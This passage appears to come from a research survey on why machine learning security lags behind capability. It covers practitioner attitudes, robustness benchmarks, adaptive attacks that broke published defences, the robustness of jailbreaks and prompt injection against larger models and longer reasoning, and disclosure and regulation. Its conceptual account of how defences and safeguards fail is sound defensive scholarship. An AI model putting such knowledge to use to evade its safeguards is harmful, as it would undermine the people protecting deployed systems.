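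Many of the reasons for low concern are sound. One respondent's training data came from clinical studies that the organisation ran itself, so outsiders had little chance to interfere. Others replaced their models so often that a stolen copy would soon be worthless. Teaching these respondents more about attacks should not change their ratings.

Other reasons were based on misunderstandings. Five explanations for dismissing evasion cited the training data, for example its high quality, although evasion does not change the training data. One person who worked with news thought membership inference unlikely because the models learned from old data and processed new data, but the attack reveals the old data. Another person cited encryption and multifactor authentication as protection against evasion, even though legitimate customers can attempt it too.

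High ratings can be misleading too. Six people who called evasion relevant did not see it as a security problem, and one suggested the model might be overfitting, meaning it had learned its training examples too closely to handle new ones well. They seem to have been worried about the model making mistakes, whether or not anyone was attacking it.

The counts in the table are approximate. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. If two people agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. The values here ranged from 0.53 to 0.79, which is high enough to trust that lack of access was a common reason for dismissing poisoning, but too low to treat a difference between three mentions and five as meaningful.

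### Safety labels and perceived security

A tool's name may also make someone worry less. Digregorio and colleagues, whose 2025 work uncovered the flaws in Keras and Skops, tested this in a survey about loading shared models, without telling participants that the survey was about security. Of the 62 people who completed it, they analysed the answers of the 53 who had loaded or shared models before. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be running each of several short programs that load a model.

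Two of the programs used Keras and differed only in whether the `safe_mode` option was on. Two others used PyTorch and differed in the `weights_only` option, which loads only the parameters.

| | Keras, `safe_mode` off | Keras, `safe_mode` on | PyTorch, `weights_only` off | PyTorch, `weights_only` on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average comfort | 4.5 | 7.8 | 5.9 | 7.0 |
| Worried that the file could run arbitrary code | 44 of 53 | 8 of 53 | 28 of 53 | 13 of 53 |

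Because the same people rated both versions, Digregorio and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with each person's change. Suppose five people's comfort ratings change by +5, +4, +3, +2 and −1. When the changes are ranked by size, ignoring their signs, the ranks of the increases add up to 14 and the single decrease has rank 1. If the option made no difference, all 32 combinations of signs would be equally likely. Four of them are at least as lopsided as this one, so *p* = 4/32 = 0.125. In the real survey, *p* was about 0.000000003 for Keras and 0.0054 for PyTorch. Both results easily remain significant after a correction for two tests.

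(The survey of 139 needed a paired test of this kind to compare one attack with another, since the same people rated them all, but its researchers used Mann-Whitney. The difference between the real attacks and the invented threat is so large that this hardly matters there.)

This comparison is stronger evidence about causes than a correlation between training and concern, because the participants and the Keras program stayed the same and only the option changed. The option must therefore explain most of the difference in comfort. However, anyone who sees two nearly identical programs can guess which is meant to be safer, and may exaggerate the difference in their answers.

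It was also reasonable for participants to feel somewhat safer, because safe mode does block one known way of hiding code in a Keras file, despite its flaws. But it is worrying that 40 of the 44 participants who were not cybersecurity specialists, and five of the nine specialists, did not consider malicious code a concern once safe mode was on. Model-sharing sites had a similar effect, as 39 of the 53 participants said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a site that scans uploads, such as Hugging Face.

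The survey can't separate the effect of a reassuring name from the effect of the protection itself. Comfort rose more for Keras's `safe_mode` than for PyTorch's `weights_only`, but `weights_only` also requires users to find the model's code themselves, which may have worried them. Researchers could isolate the effect of the name by showing one group the Keras option as `safe_mode` and another group the same option under a neutral name.

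## Technical reasons why security lags behind capability

Many researchers believe that security is lagging behind capability, while some practitioners assume that their tools will become harder to attack as they become more powerful. To make the researchers' claim testable, this section takes it to mean that, on the same task, resistance to attack has improved more slowly than performance without an attacker. Security can lag in this sense even if it improves every year, and a lag doesn't determine whether a particular system is secure enough for its use.

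### The record on CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs in ten classes, is a good place to test the claim. Researchers have measured both quantities on it since 2017, with the attacker's changes limited to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, runs the same four attacks, together called AutoAttack, on each defended model. It also records a lower score if somebody finds a stronger attack. These are the models that set a new record for their year:

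| Year | Robust accuracy | Same model's ordinary accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 44.0% | 87.1% |
| 2019 | 59.5% | 89.7% |
| 2020 | 65.9% | 91.1% |
| 2021 | 66.6% | 92.2% |
| 2023 | 71.1% | 93.3% |
| 2024 | 73.7% | 93.7% |

The first row shows the network of Mądry and colleagues. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) describes the model in the last row, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still ranks that model first. An undefended network on the same leaderboard scores 94.8% without an attacker and 0% with one.

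By 2020, ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10 had little room left to improve. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) puts the best result at 99.37% in 2019 and 99.50% from 2020 onwards. Its figure for 2018, 93.57%, must be too low, because its own list of baselines includes a 2016 network that reached 96.0%. The ordinary error rate fell eightfold in four years, from about 4% in 2016 to 0.5% in 2020, while the error rate under attack only slightly more than halved in seven years, from 56% to 26%.

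The share of errors eliminated seems a fairer measure than percentage points, because ordinary accuracy had only 4 points left to gain. Comparing percentage points would lead to the opposite conclusion, since robust accuracy rose by 30 points and ordinary accuracy by less than 4.

Scores on newer capability tests rose much faster. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026, on a corrected version of the set. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, the ARC Prize Foundation recorded a best score of 0.5% at the launch in March 2026 and 62.7% that September on its standard set-up. Comparing these scores with those on CIFAR-10 is less informative than comparing two measures on CIFAR-10, because AI companies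 have spent far more on general ability and many robustness researchers have moved on to language models. The leaderboard may therefore have stalled partly because fewer people are trying to top it.

### Comparing a worst case with an average

Robust accuracy can't exceed ordinary accuracy because it depends on the worst change that the tested attacks find for each image. A gap between 73.7% robust accuracy and 93.7% ordinary accuracy is therefore partly a result of the definitions and is not in itself evidence that security lags behind capability.

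It helps to compare standard accuracy and robust accuracy each with its own past, but the two may respond differently to the same progress. Suppose an attacker can choose among 1,000 variants of an image, and the model misreads each variant independently with a probability of 1%. The worst-case error rate, which is the chance that the model misreads at least one variant, is then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.996%. If the error rate per variant falls to 0.1%, the worst-case rate falls to 63%, and at 0.01% it falls to 10%. Slow early progress in robust accuracy could therefore hide faster progress in the error rate per variant.

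Human performance provides a more realistic ceiling for the worst-case score. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people attacked images that had fooled their best network, and estimated that human accuracy under attack would level off at about 90%. In roughly one case in ten, the attack had altered the image so much that its original label no longer fitted. Against that ceiling, the shortfall in robust accuracy fell by about two-thirds, from 46 points in 2017 to 16 in 2024, while ordinary error fell by seven-eighths in a shorter time. However, the human study was small, and the ceiling for 2017 may have been higher, because the number of images altered this much depends on which network the attacker targets.

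CIFAR-10 is also a simplified problem. Evtimov and colleagues consider small pixel changes a minor concern for deployed systems, where attackers rarely have to keep their changes small. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also call the problem a "toy", but they say resistance to small changes is necessary, though not sufficient, for robustness. They add that researchers who can't make progress on narrow problems have little hope with broader ones. That seems right about the science, but a company can still protect a fragile model by restricting access to it.

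### What training rewards

Training usually minimises the average loss, and handling very rare inputs correctly barely reduces it, even though an attacker can seek those inputs out. If a model fails on one input in a million, fixing that failure raises its accuracy by only 0.0001 percentage points.

This is the usual objective, but developers can change it. Adversarial training includes the worst case in the loss, and it works for text as well as images. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on tasks such as recognising spam, while an automated attack added ten tokens to the end of each message. On several tasks, five rounds of adversarial training cut the attack's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5%.

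The remedy requires the defender to search for the worst case, which is much harder when the model is a general assistant. Rando and colleagues point out that nobody has a formula for "harmful" that an attack could maximise. Text also consists of separate tokens, so an attacker can't change a word slightly along a gradient as he can a pixel. Rando and colleagues also say that people still find stronger attacks than automated searches do, so developers train mainly on attacks they already know.

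### Data and parameters

Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness can take many more training examples than ordinary accuracy. In one of their settings, each feature averages +1 or −1 in the first class and the opposite in the second, plus random noise. Suppose there are 10,000 features and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. The learner reverses the signs of the second class's examples, averages all the examples and uses the result as its weights. The attacker may shift each feature by 0.25.

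| Training examples | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 100 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

With one training example, the weights are mostly noise and average about 8 in size. An ordinary input still scores about 10,000 in the right direction, because the noise in the weights largely cancels out. The attacker pushes every feature, including the meaningless ones, against its weight, which lowers the score by 0.25 × 10,000 × 8 = 20,000. With ten examples, the average size of a weight falls to about 2.6, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 6,600.

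In this setting, the number of examples needed for robustness grows roughly as the square root of the number of features, even where a single example is enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues also describe data for which this gap disappears if the learner first rounds each feature to one of two values.

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), by Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke, makes a similar argument about parameters. A network can fit *n* noisy examples with roughly *n* parameters. It needs roughly *n* × *d*, where *d* is the number of features, to fit them smoothly, so that a small change in the input can cause only a small change in the output. With *p* parameters, the network's steepest slope is at least about √(*nd*/*p*), up to a constant. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 brightness values each, so *nd* is 154 million. This lower bound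 is ten times higher for a network with 1.54 million parameters than for one with 154 million. But *d* may overstate the requirement, since real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The law also sets only a minimum, so a network with enough parameters can still be fragile.

Extra data help in practice. RobustBench lists two models of the same design from the 2020 paper *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*. The model trained only on CIFAR-10's training images has a robust accuracy of 57.1%, and the one trained with additional images has 65.9%. The 2023 record holder used 50 million additional images from generative models, and the 2024 leader used 300 million.

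To see how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and fitted a formula to the loss:

*L* = *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β + *E*

Here *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the results. As *N* and *D* grow, the first two terms shrink towards zero, but *E* remains. Better synthetic images lower *E* and *B*. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off near 90% even with perfect images.

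Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 leading chips. The record model took a little over 10²¹, so the prediction extends almost a billion times beyond the largest experiment and could easily be wrong by a large factor. It also assumes present methods, though Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous record with 20% less training computation by choosing the sizes of the network and dataset more carefully.

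### The cost in ordinary accuracy

A developer may also have to give up some ordinary accuracy to gain robustness. Dimitris Tsipras and colleagues argued in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2019) that this trade-off can be unavoidable. In their example, one strong feature indicates the right class 95% of the time, and the attacker can't change it enough to matter. There are also many weak features, each slightly correlated with the right class.

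Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each with an average of 0.03 in the right direction and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum averages 300 with a standard deviation of 100, so a model that adds them up is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06 changes the average to −300, and the model is then right only 0.1% of the time. A model that uses the strong feature alone is right 95% of the time, attacked or not. Tsipras and colleagues proved that every model in this setting faces a trade-off between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack. For example, a model with 99% ordinary accuracy can have at most 19% accuracy under attack.

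Yao-Yuan Yang and colleagues argued in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) that real images do not force a choice between accuracy and robustness. They found that images of different classes in standard datasets, including CIFAR-10, were several times further apart than the usual limit on how far an attack may alter an image. In principle, a model could therefore classify every image correctly and give the same answer after any alteration within that limit. They blamed current training methods for not finding such a model.

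The later human study complicates their argument. If one attacked image in ten no longer fits its label, an attack can change the correct answer without exceeding the attacker's limit, even when no other photograph in the dataset is that close. Yang and colleagues measured distances only between existing photographs, so both findings can be true. Such changes would explain some of the loss of robust accuracy, but not why robust models also do worse on ordinary photographs.

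With present methods, robust models are less accurate than ordinary ones. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones. Where an ordinary network of exactly the same design was available, the robust models were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 14.0 points on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The CIFAR-10 figure is for the same limit of 8 brightness steps. These figures may understate the loss, because many of the ordinary results come from old training recipes and some of the robust models had extra training images.

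Robustness and ordinary accuracy have risen together despite the trade-off between them. In the 2020 pair of models, the extra images also increased ordinary accuracy, from 85.3% to 91.1%, and the record holders since 2017 have improved on both measures. A developer choosing a model today still has to give up some ordinary accuracy for robustness, but there is little evidence that the size of this loss is fixed.

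### Defences that had to go first

A defender usually has to publish or deploy a defence before the attacker decides how to get around it. Suppose a defence rounds each brightness value to the nearest of eight levels. A tiny change to a pixel normally leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and gives an ordinary gradient attack no direction in which to change the image. An attacker who knows about the rounding can apply it when running the model but ignore it when computing the gradient. This gives an approximate direction that is often accurate enough for the attack to work.

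Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this and related methods in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Of nine defences accepted at a leading conference that year, seven relied on making gradients useless. Their attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) reported that the tests behind most proposed defences had quickly turned out to be incorrect or incomplete.

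Defences kept failing after testing standards improved. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues got past 13 published defences whose developers had tried to test them with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. They picked the 13 as instructive examples, so the result doesn't show how often defences fail in general. *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025) reports similar failures among defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

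RobustBench still lists four models from 2019 and 2020 with robust accuracies between 0% and 1.4%, although they classify about 90% of ordinary images correctly. A standard test can overestimate robustness. One defence scored 71.3% under AutoAttack, but 64.2% when the test also included adversarial examples made on a related model. Bunzel names a model that scores 75.3% under AutoAttack as the most robust on CIFAR-10, but RobustBench ranks it second because a stronger attack reduced its score to 73.1%.

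Some defences have lasted, however. Mądry and colleagues reported 45.8% robust accuracy for their network in 2017. Anyone could download it and try stronger attacks in the years that followed, and the leaderboard lists it at 44.0%. Certificates from randomised smoothing hold against future attacks by construction. Going first is therefore a serious disadvantage mainly for defences that obstruct a particular method of attack.

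The order of moves can also favour the defender. In a poisoning attack, the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the developer inspects them. In deployed systems, Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers seldom succeeded on the first attempt, even with full knowledge of the software and the model. They suggest that a system stop answering after several suspicious inputs. An attack that takes fifty tries would then be much less useful, unless the attacker can practise on a copy of the system.

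### Repairing a learned flaw

When a program is missing a check, an engineer can add it, and the fix covers every input that reaches that line. A model has no single line to fix, because the parameters that make it misread one image also affect its answers to other images. Engineers usually have to retrain the model, then test whether the flaw is gone and whether anything else has changed.

Experiments by Howe and colleagues show that training a model to resist an attack can leave it vulnerable to a variation of that attack. They trained models to resist hostile text at the end of a message, then moved the text. The larger models kept most of their resistance when the text came nine-tenths of the way through the message, but no model reliably resisted it at the beginning.

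Software that uses a model's outputs can delay a repair further. Evtimov and colleagues describe systems that store these outputs and expect later ones to follow the same pattern. Engineers had to keep the old model running beside its replacement until the replacement had processed enough data, which left known flaws open for longer.

Removing knowledge from a model is also difficult. A developer may want to remove what a model knows about making biological weapons but keep the rest of its knowledge of biology. Rando and colleagues note that a model that no longer gives such information may still contain it, and an attacker who has the model's parameters may recover it by training the model further.

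Evtimov and colleagues recommend changing the defences around the model rather than the model itself, because engineers can do this quickly. Microsoft, for example, fixed EchoLeak on its own servers without customers having to do anything. This approach works well when the flaw matters only because of what the surrounding software allows. It works less well when the defence is another learned model, such as a hostile-input detector, because attackers can look for inputs that fool both models.

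### Whether more capable models are harder to attack

Making models larger does not reliably make them more secure, so developers cannot count on greater capability alone to close the gap. Howe and colleagues tested models ranging from 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and found that, without safety training, the effect of size depended on the task. In classifying film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against one with 12 billion parameters. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) likewise found that the benefit of size varied with the type of attack.

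Size was more useful in combination with safety training. Larger models learned more from each adversarial example, though each example also took more computation. Howe and colleagues then measured how much computing power an attacker needed for a 2% success rate as the defender did more adversarial training. The relationship was roughly

attacker's computation ∝ (defender's computation)^*b*, with *b* < 1

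If *b* were 0.5, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. *b* was below 1 for every model size tested, so the attacker gained when both sides doubled their compute. This doesn't mean that attacks take little compute, because this attacker has to repeat the attack for every message, while the defender trains the model once. Attacks on larger models also took more compute relative to training. If that trend continued, the advantage could eventually pass to the defender, though nobody has shown this beyond the sizes tested.

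Giving models more time to reason seems more promising. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reason for longer before answering. In many cases the attacks' success rate fell towards zero without any adversarial training for those tasks, though there were important exceptions. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning helps most when the model is already fairly robust. If so, extra reasoning would be more useful alongside adversarial training than in place of it.

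The benefit also depends on what the attacker can see. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that smaller open models gained from longer reasoning, but found that the effect reversed if the attacker could read the intermediate steps. One possible reason is that each extra step adds another chance of revealing something forbidden. If that chance were 1% per step, ten independent steps would reveal it about 10% of the time and 100 steps about 63% of the time. Hiding the steps helps, but Wu and colleagues warn that attackers may extract them anyway, or exploit models that use tools while reasoning.

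Newer models resist many familiar prompt injections, but rewritten attacks can still succeed, as some did against GPT-5.6-Luna in the office tasks described earlier. Wang and colleagues, who built the DataFilter defence, don't expect larger models alone to solve the problem. They say the most advanced optimised attacks can break every existing defence.

Rando and colleagues accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but argue that worst-case security has barely improved. Some researchers reply that jailbreaks should be easier to prevent than adversarial images, because a model that must never explain how to build a bomb doesn't have to judge when explaining it would be the right response. Rando and colleagues answer that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions.

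Lowering the average success rate of attacks helps less against an attacker who can try many times. Suppose a new model reduces the success rate of a typical jailbreak attempt from 10% to 0.1%. For a 99% chance of at least one success, an attacker would need about 4,600 independent attempts instead of 44. That would discourage most people who type their own prompts, and it counts as progress if the aim of security is to make attacks not worth the effort. An attacker who automates the attempts might continue until one succeeded, unless the provider closed the account first.

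Outsiders have trouble measuring even this kind of progress on commercial models. Providers change their models and filters without notice, so researchers can't easily repeat an old test. Researchers also often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and some of these judges count any answer other than a refusal as a success, even if the answer is harmless.

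## Organisational and economic reasons why models go undefended

Technical difficulty explains why no defence is complete, but it doesn't explain why a company would skip query limits, monitoring or tests against known attacks, all of which exist. In *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) looked for other reasons by interviewing 21 data scientists and engineers. They recruited participants on the freelancing site Upwork and paid them $89 for 90 minutes. The job offer didn't mention security, so it would not mainly attract people already interested in the subject.

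Nearly half of the participants in Mink and colleagues' study did not know about attacks on models. Only one participant had put a defence in place, and none monitored a deployed model for attacks. The researchers attribute this to weak motivation and education, an inability to assess the risk, and organisational goals that favoured other work.

### Three barriers

Participants mostly learned what a project, a client, a compliance rule or a degree required, which almost never included attacks on models. Company security training covered passwords and phishing. Nobody had come across the subject in an online course. Three people had studied it at university and could each name a threat, but none could describe a defence in concrete terms. Several others knew of it only from podcasts or social media. Only one participant, a data scientist in defence intelligence, had assigned work that included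 such attacks, and even that team had to convince data suppliers that the attacks were real.

Participants who wanted to assess the risk lacked the means. They measured accuracy, and some also tried odd inputs by hand. One offered colleagues a treat if they could break the model. This may expose obvious failures but is unlikely to find the weaknesses that a gradient attack would. Only one participant had tested a model against deliberate attacks before release.

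Some participants also misjudged what an attacker needs. One, whose company let outsiders query its models, thought attackers could use adversarial examples only after breaking into its internal systems. A data science manager in banking trusted the general security team to stop attacks, although clients could send inputs and see outputs, which is all that membership inference requires. Similar mistakes appeared during the interviews even after the researchers had defined the attacks, and only a detailed discussion corrected them. A short awareness course might therefore leave people confident in mistaken beliefs.

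The first organisational barrier was the separation between teams. Data scientists often didn't know how their data had been collected, and a data engineer didn't know what models others would build from it. This makes poisoning hard to deal with, because it enters through one team's work and shows up in another's. Different participants said that security staff, web developers or the company's owner were responsible for protecting models. Participants also had to meet deadlines and maintain accuracy. One said that a bank would not give up accuracy, because errors cost it money, so the security staff would have to adapt. Another thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could ruin the whole project.

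### Whether ignorance is the explanation

Fewer than half of the 21 people had been unaware of the attacks, so at least 11 had known about them. At most one of those had a defence, so at least ten knew about the attacks but had no defence. Ignorance of the attacks therefore cannot fully explain why this group lacked defences.

Knowing that attacks exist, however, is only minimal knowledge, and a few participants confused adversarial machine learning with generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing synthetic data. One reason for ignorance is that learning about attacks takes time, which a practitioner may reasonably spend on something else if no client or manager asks for it. Several participants wanted to learn more once they had heard about the attacks, but nobody checked whether they did, or whether their employers would have let them act on what they learned.

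The study can't show how much each barrier matters. Only one system was defended, so there was no comparison group, and the researchers did not set out to measure how common each problem is. Their participants were between 23 and 37 years old, and freelancers may have less influence over budgets than permanent staff. In the survey of 139 practitioners, respondents who had experienced a circumvention reported more protective measures, which offers some support for motives other than knowledge.

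### What a defence is worth to a company

Suppose one of these practitioners learned everything there is to know about attacks. The employer would still have to decide whether a defence was worth paying for. It is if

*c* + *a* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *L*

where *c* is the yearly cost of the defence, *a* is the yearly value of any accuracy or speed it sacrifices, *p*₀ and *p*₁ are the yearly chances of a successful attack without and with it, and *L* is the loss from an attack. If a company has a 2% chance of losing $500,000, halving that chance is worth 0.01 × $500,000, or $5,000 a year. At $1,000 a day, that pays for five days of an engineer's time.

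Lost accuracy alone can cost more than that. A lender whose model makes a million decisions a year, with each error costing $10, would lose $10,000 a year if a defence lowered accuracy by 0.1 percentage points. The robust image models described earlier were about eight points less accurate than ordinary ones.

The participant from defence intelligence thought an adequate defence would take three or four specialists and "millions of dollars a year". A team that costs $2 million a year and halves the risk pays for itself only if the expected loss is at least $4 million a year, such as a 2% annual chance of losing $200 million. A risk that large is plausible for a large bank but not for a small retailer.

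A defence that is too expensive for one company can be worthwhile when many share the cost. If the maintainers of a popular library spend $1 million on a defence that 10,000 companies use, it costs $100 per company. Participants said they would look for a ready-made package or a function in their cloud service. Free toolkits already existed, but none of the participants knew of them, so in this case ignorance was an obstacle, though an easily removed one.

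The hardest number to find is *p*₀. A defence that costs $20,000 and halves the risk saves $5,000 if *p*₀ is 2% and $50,000 if it is 20%, so it is worth buying only in the second case. A company that doesn't monitor its model might notice no attacks in either case. Mink and colleagues recommend starting with lightweight monitoring, which barely affects the model's performance and helps a company decide whether to spend more.

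### When neglect is reasonable

Leaving a model undefended is reasonable if outsiders can't influence it, if they would gain nothing by doing so, or if the company could cheaply undo the damage. Security teams make similar choices about ordinary software. At a forum the CVE Program (2026) held in July on the large number of newly discovered software flaws, one speaker argued that only a small fraction of published flaws need urgent action, and another argued that fixing them all is unrealistic.

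The participant who thought attackers needed access to internal systems, by contrast, had a false reason for not worrying. The company may still have been safe, perhaps because nobody cared to attack it. If correcting the facts about access and repeating the calculation changes the answer, the neglect rested on a mistake.

Even a correct calculation covers only the company's own losses. Suppose the same attack would also cost customers and other outsiders $3 million, and the defence costs $12,000 a year.

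| | Company's losses only | Everyone's losses |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from an attack | $500,000 | $3,500,000 |
| Value of halving a 2% chance | $5,000 | $35,000 |
| Yearly cost of the defence | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Net result of buying it | −$7,000 | +$23,000 |

The company saves money by refusing a defence that would leave society better off. Economists call a cost that falls on people outside the decision an externality. Making the company pay for all the harm would align the two columns, but only if it could pay. A company worth $1 million cannot lose more than that, so halving the risk is worth at most $10,000 to its owners, which is still less than the defence costs.

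Owners may also spend more on preventing model extraction than the harm to society would justify. When a rival copies a model, part of the owner's loss is a gain for the rival and its customers. However, widespread copying could also discourage companies from building new models.

### What AI companies pay outsiders to report

Companies show which flaws matter to them by the reports they invite. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors. Forty per cent ran a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, and 36% had no public reporting channel. Only 8% of model providers lacked a channel, compared with 68% of data science and machine learning platforms.

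Only 18% of vendors mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The table shows how often those policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of them.

| Reported problem | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
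| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |

This is roughly what one would expect from companies that count only their own losses. Extraction costs the vendor money, while a jailbreak often harms people outside the company. Vendors give other reasons, though. Google states in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and that preventing all of them may be infeasible. A bounty for something easy to find and impossible to fix would also be expensive. Low rewards don't seem to be the problem where vendors do accept reports. Of 33 bounty programmes with public rewards for AI flaws, 20 paid the same as for other flaws, nine paid more and four paid less.

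A flaw is harder to report when it affects several companies' models, as a transferable adversarial example can. *FLARE-AI* (2026) describes a formal protocol for coordinating reports among several vendors, but says the existing disclosure system has little precedent for many flaws specific to machine learning.

### Identifiers and severity scores

In ordinary software, a reported flaw usually gets a number on the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list, so everyone can tell which flaw is meant. It also gets a severity score, which helps customers decide what to fix first.

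This works for prompt injection when the flaw lies in an application. A GCVE record describes how attackers could use prompt injection to read a private discussion in GitLab, a platform for managing code. It lists the affected versions, so a customer running 17.8.1 can see that 17.8.2 is not affected. Prompt injection also has an entry in a companion catalogue of general types of weakness. The entry was submitted in June 2024, according to its history published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer incident response centre.

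Flaws in the model itself fit the CVE system less well. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that a CVE number should identify a specific weakness that somebody can fix. Any model with unrestricted access is open to extraction or adversarial examples, so a number for each model would only repeat a known risk. NVIDIA's one exception is a model with a deliberately planted backdoor, because customers can identify that file and stop using it. According to minutes of the CVE Board (2025), a working group drafting guidance on AI flaws took a similar view, holding that most problems arise in applications.

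The argument is sound for assigning CVE numbers, but it doesn't help a customer choosing between two models, who would want to know which is weaker. Models differ greatly in how well they resist attack. Comparable test results would show the difference better than a CVE number, but somebody has to produce them. NVIDIA also publishes models, so it has an interest in placing responsibility with the applications.

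*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) used a system of AI agents to sort about 128,000 CVE records from 2021 to 2025. The system classed 1.05% as ordinary flaws in AI software and 0.52%, or about 670 records, as involving attacks on models. If it wrongly put just 0.5% of the other records in the attack group, those errors would make up nearly all of that group, so the figure is only a rough guide. Maugeri sorted the attack group using NIST's 2025 attack taxonomy and found some categories underrepresented. The taxonomy names kinds of attack, not flaws in particular products, so it can't replace CVE.

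*Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security discussions about AI projects on GitHub and Hugging Face, fewer than 0.1% of which had a CVE number. Many of these discussions may concern the same flaw, or no real flaw, so the figure doesn't show what share of flaws went unrecorded. The public AI Vulnerability Database, a specialised list, has not filled the gap. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) counts 40 vulnerabilities in it, 13 from 2022 and 27 from 2023.

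The ordinary system for tracking software vulnerabilities is also under strain. In April 2026, NIST announced that it would stop trying to analyse every CVE record in its National Vulnerability Database. Submissions rose by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (MeriTalk, 2026). NIST now gives priority to flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, software that the US government uses, and critical software. It lists the rest as "Not Scheduled" and no longer routinely adds its own severity score if the record already has one (ExecutiveGov, *NIST Revamps Vulnerability Database Prioritization to Manage CVE Surge*). Customers will therefore depend more often on a score from the vendor, which has a reason to play the flaw down.

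### What the EU will require

A law can make companies take account of harm to outsiders. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and keep it throughout their lifecycle, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. High-risk systems include many used in hiring and lending, as well as AI used as a safety component in products such as machinery.

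The fifth paragraph of the article deals with attackers. Systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", providers must have measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control several kinds of attack:

- poisoning of the training data, or of pre-trained components
- adversarial examples
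- attacks on confidentiality
- attacks that exploit other flaws in the model

The law firm Lewis Silkin points out that the duty is proportionate, so measures only have to suit the circumstances and the risks. If outsiders cannot tamper with a provider's training data, the provider may need to do little about poisoning. But a provider that only assumes its data is safe, like the bank manager who trusted the security team, could wrongly decide the same.

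Article 15 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act doesn't say how much resistance to attacks is enough. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the provisions and a gap between their legal terms and those used in machine learning research. Researchers, for example, use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks, whereas Article 15 treats attacks under cybersecurity. Nolte et al. intend their analysis to help those writing the technical standards and measurement methods that would make the requirements precise.

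Most of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. After the 2026 amendments, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page gives 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, a delay of 16 months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, a delay of a year. There is a fair argument for waiting, because a provider can't know whether its system complies until there is a standard. But the delay also removes a reason to start keeping logs and testing against known attacks, which providers can do without a standard.

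### Audits and insurance

Without a standard, an auditor can confirm that a company ran its tests and kept its logs, but has no agreed threshold for calling a model secure. Even a model that scores well may score worse once someone designs a better attack.

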